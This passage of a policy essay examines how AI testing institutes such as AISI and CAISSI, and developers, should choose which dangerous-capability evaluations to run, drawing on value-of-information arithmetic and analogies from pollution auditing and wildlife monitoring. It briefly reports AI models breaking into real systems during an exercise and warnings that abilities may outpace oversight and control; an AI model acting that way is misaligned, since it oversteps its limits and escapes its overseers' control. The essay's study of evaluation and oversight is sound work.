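AISI has a much larger budget, £66 million a year, and priority access to government supercomputers. It has tested more than 30 advanced models and employs over 100 technical staff, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) from DSIT, the department that runs it.

Even AISI, the largest government team in the field, has to ration its effort. Its agenda lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help someone make a weapon), other crime, autonomous systems, effects on society, and AI that manipulates people. If AISI divided its 100 technical staff evenly among these areas, each would have about 17 people, and fewer if some staff worked on general methods or safeguards research.

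To choose areas, AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. These are good reasons to work on a risk, but they don't show that another measurement would be useful. Help with known pathogens would meet all three criteria, even though the test in the example has no value. The agenda comes closer to addressing the value of information where it lists its audiences as officials making policy, people writing international standards, and developers who can fix a model before release.

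Within one area, AISI also runs the tests that take less effort first. For cyber misuse, it has built more than 80 automated tests that can run quickly before a release. These tests often underestimate what a model can do, so teams of security and AI experts then probe the model by hand, before and after release.

AISI says the list of threats on its agenda may change as evidence comes in from across government, and it was exploring ways to combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material. By November 2026 its most prominent warning concerned AI that helps to build AI. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a letter from AISI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, warning that abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI said it was highly uncertain about this. A severe risk that experts are very unsure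 about is a much better candidate for testing than one they already accept.

At the same hearing, Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise could come from better reporting, but such figures can still change what a team expects of attackers, because they provide evidence about attackers that model tests cannot.

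In October, the British government also increased spending on testing and defence. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, nearly twice its annual budget, and £165 million for biosecurity. Of the biosecurity money, £100 million is for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and the rest is for surveillance and medical countermeasures. Those defences would be useful even if nobody measured exactly how much AI helps an attacker.

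The American counterpart, CAISSI, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also assess foreign systems and check them for hidden back doors. In March, NIST (2026) gave it five areas of focus: the spread of AI through the American economy, support abroad for American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries.

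Concentrating on demonstrable risks keeps a small centre from speculating and gives officials evidence they can explain. But a risk that someone has already demonstrated is more likely to be established, and so less likely to need another test. A team that tested only demonstrable risks would never test for self-copying in the example, even with a loss of 1,000.

CAISI has had to choose among threat models with far less money than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. IFP estimates CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, and the White House requested $27 million for 2027. IFP thinks that $26 million would pay for basic tests of the most serious risks, and that doing everything the government has asked would take $84 million. IFP is campaigning for a larger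 budget, so the $84 million figure may be too high, but CAISI's funding is so far below it that CAISI must be leaving some of its tasks undone.

CAISSI may have bigger problems than money. Transformer reports that CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government blocked the model, but that its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. In June the administration also stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter that month to two White House officials with questions about the reported order.

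CAISI may be moving closer to decision-makers. In October the government was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science and cyber directors, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move could make the centre's tests more useful, but it could also leave fewer senior people to run them.

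### Who covers what

Agencies within each country divide some of the work. In the United States, CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on methods. IFP expects agencies with the right specialists to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and would assign few CAISSI staff to general tests of ability because companies already do those well. In Britain, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre on cyberattacks and with the Home Office and police on crime.

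The arrangement between the two countries is looser. The institutes have agreed to share research and testing, and NIST lists a joint exercise among its recent work. CAISSI has published several assessments of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, while AISI has been more prominent in finding flaws in American ones. Transformer notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISSI. But both institutes still work on cyberattacks.

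Some overlap is useful, because a second team with different methods may catch the first team's mistakes. Overlap is wasteful when the second team would have trusted the first team's result but never saw it. A ban on publication therefore wastes other evaluators' time. CAISSI can still help them by improving methods, and its draft guide to uplift studies is open for comment until February 2027.

### A plan for a team of five

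Five people have 65 staff-weeks in a quarter. After leave, meetings and reports, perhaps 50 remain. One reasonable way to divide them is:

| Work | Staff-weeks |
|---|---|
| Tests that could change a decision this quarter | 22 |
| Building tests for later models | 12 |
| Threats that are not on the list | 6 |
| Reserve for an unexpected release or incident | 6 |
| Cheap checks on settled questions | 4 |

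The team should list the decisions due in the next six months before it chooses any tests. For each decision, it should write down who will make it, when, and what they would do if they learned nothing more. A test that takes five weeks can't inform a release decision due in three. Threats that would lead to the same safeguard should share one entry.

Next, whoever proposes a test names a plausible result that would change one of those decisions. If they can't, the team drops the test. The team should also drop any test that another group has already done well enough, after reading that group's methods to check. This step is likely to save more time than any later calculation, and it requires only a rough idea of the risk.

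Some questions will now be closed, but they still need quick checks to detect whether a trigger for reopening them has been met. These checks include the short automated tests and the daily dummy requests to the filters. Four weeks is enough for them if they are mostly automated. If they start to take longer, the team should ask whether it has slipped back into full testing.

The team must choose which of the remaining tests to run in the 22 weeks. With fewer than a dozen candidates, it can write out several complete plans and compare them, checking that the right specialists are free. It should prefer a plan that still looks good under different priors. Tests for later models have a separate budget because urgent work would otherwise displace them every quarter.

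The six weeks for unlisted threats are probably the most important to protect, because they are also the easiest to cut. One person at a time can read incident reports, watch how customers use new models, and ask people outside the field what worries them. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real until its models had broken into real systems. Six weeks would not reliably reveal a gap like that in advance, but a team that works only on its existing list is very unlikely to notice one. Any threat that looks worth testing should get a short pilot before it competes for a full test.

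The reserve is for a surprise release or an accident at another company. If neither has happened by the tenth week, the team can use the reserve for the next test in its plan.

The team should set the review date before the quarter starts. At the review, it compares how long each test took with how long it was expected to take, since people tend to underestimate this, and checks what happened to the decision the test was meant to inform. It should not cut a test merely because the decision stayed the same, since the opposite result might have changed it.

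## Reasons to keep measuring an established risk

Conservation biologists have argued for years about when to stop monitoring a species. Some organisations spend nearly half their budgets on monitoring wildlife, although studies rarely find that this helps a species more than spending the same money on protecting it. In *Monitoring does not always count*, McDonald-Madden (2010) offered managers a decision tree that considers only whether monitoring would improve how they manage a species. Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues thought this kind of analysis was too narrow. In *How monitoring matters for nature conservation*, they listed 15 reasons to monitor, including raising awareness and preparing the ground for new policy.

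Most arguments for continuing to test AI models for an established risk are based on a decision that the value-of-information calculation left out. An evaluator can answer these arguments by adding that decision and recalculating. Recalculating can't answer the few objections to the method itself, which are that nobody can predict what a measurement will be useful for or that the person doing the calculation has a stake in the result.

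### How much protection to buy

Knowing that a harm is real does not show how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose a government can choose among the following options, and that the expected loss without protection is 30, 100 or 1,000. The last three columns add the cost of each option to the loss that remains:

| Option | Cost | Loss prevented | Total if loss is 30 | Total if loss is 100 | Total if loss is 1,000 |
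|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Filters | 10 | 50% | 25 | 60 | 510 |
| Filters and vetted users | 30 | 80% | 36 | 50 | 230 |
| National defence programme | 100 | 95% | 102 | 105 | 150 |

The best choice differs in each case. If the three sizes are equally likely, filters with vetted users have the lowest average total, at 105. A government that knew the size could bring the average down to 75, so the information is worth up to 30 even though everyone accepts that the harm is real.

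This is a good argument for measuring size, but it supports only tests whose results would differ between the three cases. A model would get the same score on a virology quiz in all of them. A large laboratory trial could help, as could police evidence on how many people are trying to make weapons. The estimate doesn't always have to be precise. In this example the best choice changes at losses of 20, 67 and 467, so an estimate of 1,000 that might be wrong by a factor of two is good enough, but an estimate of 100 with the same margin is not, because the true loss could be above or below 67.

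A harder problem is that a trial's results may be out of date by the time they arrive. When it published the third version of its safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. A government planning laboratories and vaccine stocks for the next decade can still use the results of such a trial as a rough minimum for how much models help, as long as newer models help at least as much as the old ones.

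### Convincing someone else

An evaluator may be convinced of a risk when a regulator, a court or the public is not. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. It found that it could install safeguards as a precaution despite its own uncertainty, but that this uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders. Large trials of streptokinase persuaded doctors of something that the pooled results already suggested, so further evidence can be worth gathering to convince others.

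The legislator in the earlier example will pass a law costing 50 if the chance of losing 100 is above 50%. The legislator puts that chance at 20%, and an evaluator puts it at 90%. An alarming result from a test that is right 90% of the time would raise the legislator's estimate to 69%, and the law would pass. By the evaluator's estimate, running the test is worth 40 to society, even though it would not change the developer's safeguards. But if the legislator believes the test is right only 70% of the time, an alarming result would raise the legislator's estimate to only 37%, and the law would still fail.

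Before designing a test, the evaluator should therefore identify the audience and ask what result would change its decision. If a legislator can't think of one, the test won't persuade them. A court may want evidence about one company's product rather than about AI models in general, and a regulator may want a method its own staff can repeat.

Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, argued that onlookers must be able to see that testers could not have designed a test to get the answer they wanted. This favours simple tests, since every arbitrary choice is another chance to steer the result. But simpler methods can fit the data less well. METR has acknowledged that a more flexible curve would suit its time-horizon data better, and it kept the simpler one partly to make its methods easy to understand. Ngo also thought that a test designed both to produce insight and to persuade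 would probably do neither well.

Ngo expected product releases, demonstrations and minor accidents to prompt more action than tests would. This fits what happened at Anthropic this summer, when the company raised its rating for misalignment after models broke into real systems. Ngo also thought that tests of whether AI can automate AI research would worry only people who already feared a catastrophe. A reader disagreed and expected such automation to make the danger seem less like science fiction to everyone else. Surveying people who don't already fear a catastrophe would be a much easier way to find out than building the test.

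### Keeping a series going

A long series of measurements can show a trend that no single study would reveal. Helmstedt and colleagues give the example of bird surveys, run across North America since 1966 and across Europe since 1980, which revealed declines that led governments to change their policies.

Some benefits of continued measurement are impossible to foresee. Charles David Keeling's record of carbon dioxide in the air began as a way to track the gas. In the 1990s he used it to show that the northern hemisphere was absorbing more carbon dioxide than expected and that its growing season had lengthened. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which kept the record, considers access to the longest series a key factor in those discoveries. Nobody could have included the discoveries in a value-of-information calculation beforehand. Helmstedt and colleagues accept that basic research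 in general has this problem and call the right amount to invest "essentially unknowable".

Accepting this argument means rejecting the calculation, but it would justify measuring almost anything forever. A sensible response is to give open-ended measurement a small fixed share of the budget and spend it on the series that would be hardest to restart. A series can also continue with less money. According to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, Keeling's son Ralph kept the record going with fewer staff on about $350,000 a year, half of what he had received before one of his funders withdrew.

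The World Health Organization (WHO) stopped reporting worldwide counts of confirmed cases in July 2009, during the influenza pandemic, after issuing 58 reports, according to CIDRAP's *WHO suspends reporting of H1N1 case counts* (2009). By then the virus was certain to spread further. WHO explained in its *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 3 (revised)* (2009) that confirming every case was taking up most of the laboratory capacity in some countries, leaving little for investigating severe cases. It still asked newly affected countries to report their first cases, and all countries to watch for unusual clusters of severe illness. It also asked even countries with few laboratories to test at least ten samples a week for changes in the virus.

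Testing ten samples a week is enough to detect a common change but slow to detect a rare one. If a new variant caused 5% of infections, ten random samples would have a 40% chance of including it, and four weeks of samples would have an 87% chance. People misread the full count, which was a worse problem. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP that nearly everyone treated confirmed cases as the true number of infections. This made the pandemic look smaller, and the virus deadlier, than it was.

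For AI models, it is most useful to keep checking how the results of cheap tests relate to those of expensive ones. Suppose an uplift trial costs 20 times as much as a quick test. Running both on eight successive models would cost as much as 168 quick tests. Running the quick test on all eight but the trial only on the first and fifth would cost as much as 48, and would still show whether a rise in the quick score went with a rise in what people could do. When a team replaces a saturated test, it should also run the new one on a few older models so that the two series of results overlap.

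### Testing as a deterrent

If developers take more care because they expect a test, the prospect of testing lowers the chance of harm before anyone sees a result. The formulas for the value of a test leave out this effect because they treat the chance of harm as fixed. To include it, the calculation has to account for the developer's decision about how careful to be.

Some of the best evidence comes from air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles on only one day in six, and publishes the dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit. Zou found no gap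 near sites that measured every day. Local governments were also about 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less, on monitored days.

When 490 of the sites closed, pollution around them rose on what had been the monitored days, which eliminated the gap between those days and unmonitored ones. This is fairly direct evidence that monitoring deterred pollution, though mainly on the days it took place. Average pollution around the closed sites rose by only about 0.9%, which could have been chance.

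The EPA's Office of Inspector General later found larger gaps. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reported that fine-particle pollution was about 4% higher when daily sites were offline and 9% higher when sites that measure one day in three were offline. Zou had found no significant gap at sites on the one-day-in-three schedule, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The inspectors stressed that they had no proof of bad intent at any site, but the EPA agreed to restrict who receives the schedule and to check the monitors against other measurements.

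Workplace inspections have had a smaller effect than early results suggested. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* summarises a study of 409 randomly inspected Californian firms. Injuries fell by 9.5% and their cost by 26% compared with similar firms. The department rates this evidence as moderate because the researchers did not know which firms had been eligible for random selection and had to choose a comparison group themselves.

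A later study used a real lottery among 13,251 of the country's most dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen for inspection cut serious injuries by only 3%, with a p-value of 0.07. This study is the better guide to the effect of an inspection. Even so, each inspection cost about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries. That is roughly $4,250 per injury prevented, which is cheap if the effect is real. The study would also miss part of the deterrent effect, because workplaces that weren't chosen knew inspectors might still come.

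This evidence suggests that deterrence depends more on surprise and penalties than on the number of tests, though none of it concerns AI developers, who may respond differently. Suppose a developer saves 2 by leaving the filters off one product and pays a penalty of 12 if an inspector finds out. If each product has a 20% chance of being checked, the expected penalty is 2.4, so the developer is better off installing the filters. If the chance is 10%, the expected penalty is 1.2, so the developer gains by omitting them. Inspectors can therefore leave four in five products untested, as long as nobody can predict which ones and a check always finds missing filters.

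The test must also cover something the developer would otherwise neglect, such as filters or security. Another virology test does very little to deter such neglect if the developer has already acknowledged that its model can answer virology questions.

### When a developer declares the question settled

All of these replies assume that the people doing the calculation choose their numbers honestly. A developer that declares a question settled may be trying to avoid an unwelcome result. This is most worrying when the developer concludes that its model is safe. A developer that concedes the danger and keeps its safeguards has less to hide, but it might still avoid measuring the size of the harm because a large estimate could lead to a costly law.

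Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured the effect of such a conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hire and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. They found that auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

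Duflo and colleagues then randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a different system. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund, so the auditors no longer depended on the factory for work. Other engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

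AI developers mostly test their own models. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that developers published high scores and then declared their models safe without explaining why. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three biology tests and was close to the maximum on a fourth, but OpenAI did not say why it thought o3 fell short of a dangerous level, or what score would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic said in one report that a biology test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger, and left that warning out of its next report.

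Stein-Perlman also suspected that developers' tests were not showing the full capabilities of their models. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a model that had already scored 0.51 in METR's testing, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on another test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one.

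Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they looked bad, and they concern models from 2024 and 2025. All three companies have since added safeguards against biological weapons. But the complaint that developers don't say what would change their minds still applies, as Mowshowitz's criticism of Anthropic's November decision on novel weapons shows.

A developer could answer much of this by publishing a short notice whenever it stops testing for a harm. The notice would give:

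- the decision that the test used to inform, and who makes it
- the result that would have changed that decision
- the developer's estimate of the risk and of the test's accuracy
- the model version, tools and number of attempts in the last test
- the events that would reopen the question

Outsiders could then redo the calculation with their own numbers. Anthropic's rule for omitting expensive tests already gives a reason for stopping, but readers also need to know what result would have changed the company's decision. Stein-Perlman thinks such explanations should be easy to provide, and that better testing and real accountability would take more work.

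A company cannot disclose a result that nobody obtained, so a decision to stop measuring also needs outside approval. Under the policy that Anthropic introduced in February, outside experts must review its risk reports in certain circumstances, with few or no redactions and no major conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate sections on choosing the reviewers and on their access. This is a clear improvement, but a company that appoints its own reviewers keeps part of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A regulator or a shared industry fund could assign and pay the reviewers instead, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without notice. Reviewers would have to approve only decisions to stop, so their workload could be small.

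Outsiders can also look for suspicious gaps in measurement. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a way to detect whether local governments skip pollution measurements when they forecast bad air. A similar check for AI would look at whether developers omit expensive studies more often for models that did well on the quick tests. Each company releases only a few major models a year, so such a pattern would take a long time to show up.

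### Whether measurement helps at all

Some critics think that evaluators already measure too much. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, argues that the time-horizon graph is more useful to AI companies and investors than to the public. Safety researchers use the graph to plan their work, but the venture capital firm Sequoia also cited it in January as the "one exponential curve to bet on". The author compares the graph to Moore's law, the prediction about computer chips that became a target for the industry, and thinks, though with some doubt, that on balance it increases the danger from AI.

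Free information can't do harm on average when one person makes the decision, because that person can ignore it, but it can do harm when there are several decision-makers. Suppose a result has a 20% chance of leading to a law that does 10 units of good and an 80% chance of attracting investment that does 3 units of harm. Publishing it then does 0.4 units of net harm on average. If the chances are 30% and 70% instead, publishing does 0.9 units of net good on average. An evaluator who counts only the helpful decisions will overestimate the value of a test.

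One reader pointed out that METR had used the graph to judge that further development after GPT-5.1 would pose little risk for about six months. The author's best counterargument was that governments seem to learn from such evidence. The reader also replied that the graph appeared only in March 2025, after several of the models on it, and that progress depends on computing power and research rather than on anyone's belief in a trend. This reply is weak because investors pay for the computing power, and their belief in the trend can affect how much they spend.

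Neither side showed that anyone would have decided differently without the graph. A list of investors or officials who cite a result is poor evidence of its effect. The essay's case is therefore unproven, but its question is the right one to ask of any test. The author doesn't oppose measurement in general, and praises METR's tests of how easily people can monitor a model because a developer can respond to a bad result by making the model easier to monitor.

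Errors also do more harm when a measurement is influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that the software tasks were artificial and that METR had based its human completion times on a small, biased sample. If the graph affects investment and policy, those faults matter more than they would in a paper that few people read.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment results, which shows that a test can stop a release. In 2025 it was still reasonable to doubt, as Stein-Perlman did, that dangerous-capability tests had much effect on what companies do.

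### Why institutions keep measuring

Institutions often keep measuring something for reasons unrelated to these arguments. Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever* (2026) describes monitoring programmes that continue because they have always existed. Helmstedt and colleagues report that scientists study some threatened species well past the point where more data could change how anyone protects them. In *Counting the books while the library burns* (2013), Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle collected cases in which people monitored a species until it died out, and blamed programmes that had no plan for acting on the data.

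AI evaluators have similar incentives, because rerunning an existing test takes far less work than building a new one. Suppose a report on a familiar test takes three weeks and one on a new threat takes fifteen. A team whose funder counts reports can produce five reports on familiar tests in the time it needs for one on a new threat. Ngo noted that evaluation research is unusually easy to start, and worried that people were doing it mainly because something had to be done.

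Managers probably also keep tests to avoid blame. If a manager cancels a test and the harm then occurs, everyone will know who cancelled it, whereas few people will ask which other test the team could have run if the manager keeps the test and a different harm occurs.

Funders can also be too impatient with routine measurement. *Earth monitoring*, an essay in the journal Nature, recounts that Keeling was once ordered to guarantee two discoveries a year. Judging his work by that standard would have cut off funding for a valuable series of measurements. Funders who count reports instead would keep paying for a series even if it were useless. It would be better to ask which decisions a team's work has informed and which of its tests the team has stopped.

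Helmstedt and colleagues recommend monitoring only for an explicit reason, but almost any programme would fit one of the 15 reasons on the list. They also want organisations to explain how the data would lead to a better outcome, which is much harder to fake. An evaluation team could apply this by giving every recurring test an end date, when it would lapse unless someone named the next decision it could change and the person who would make it.
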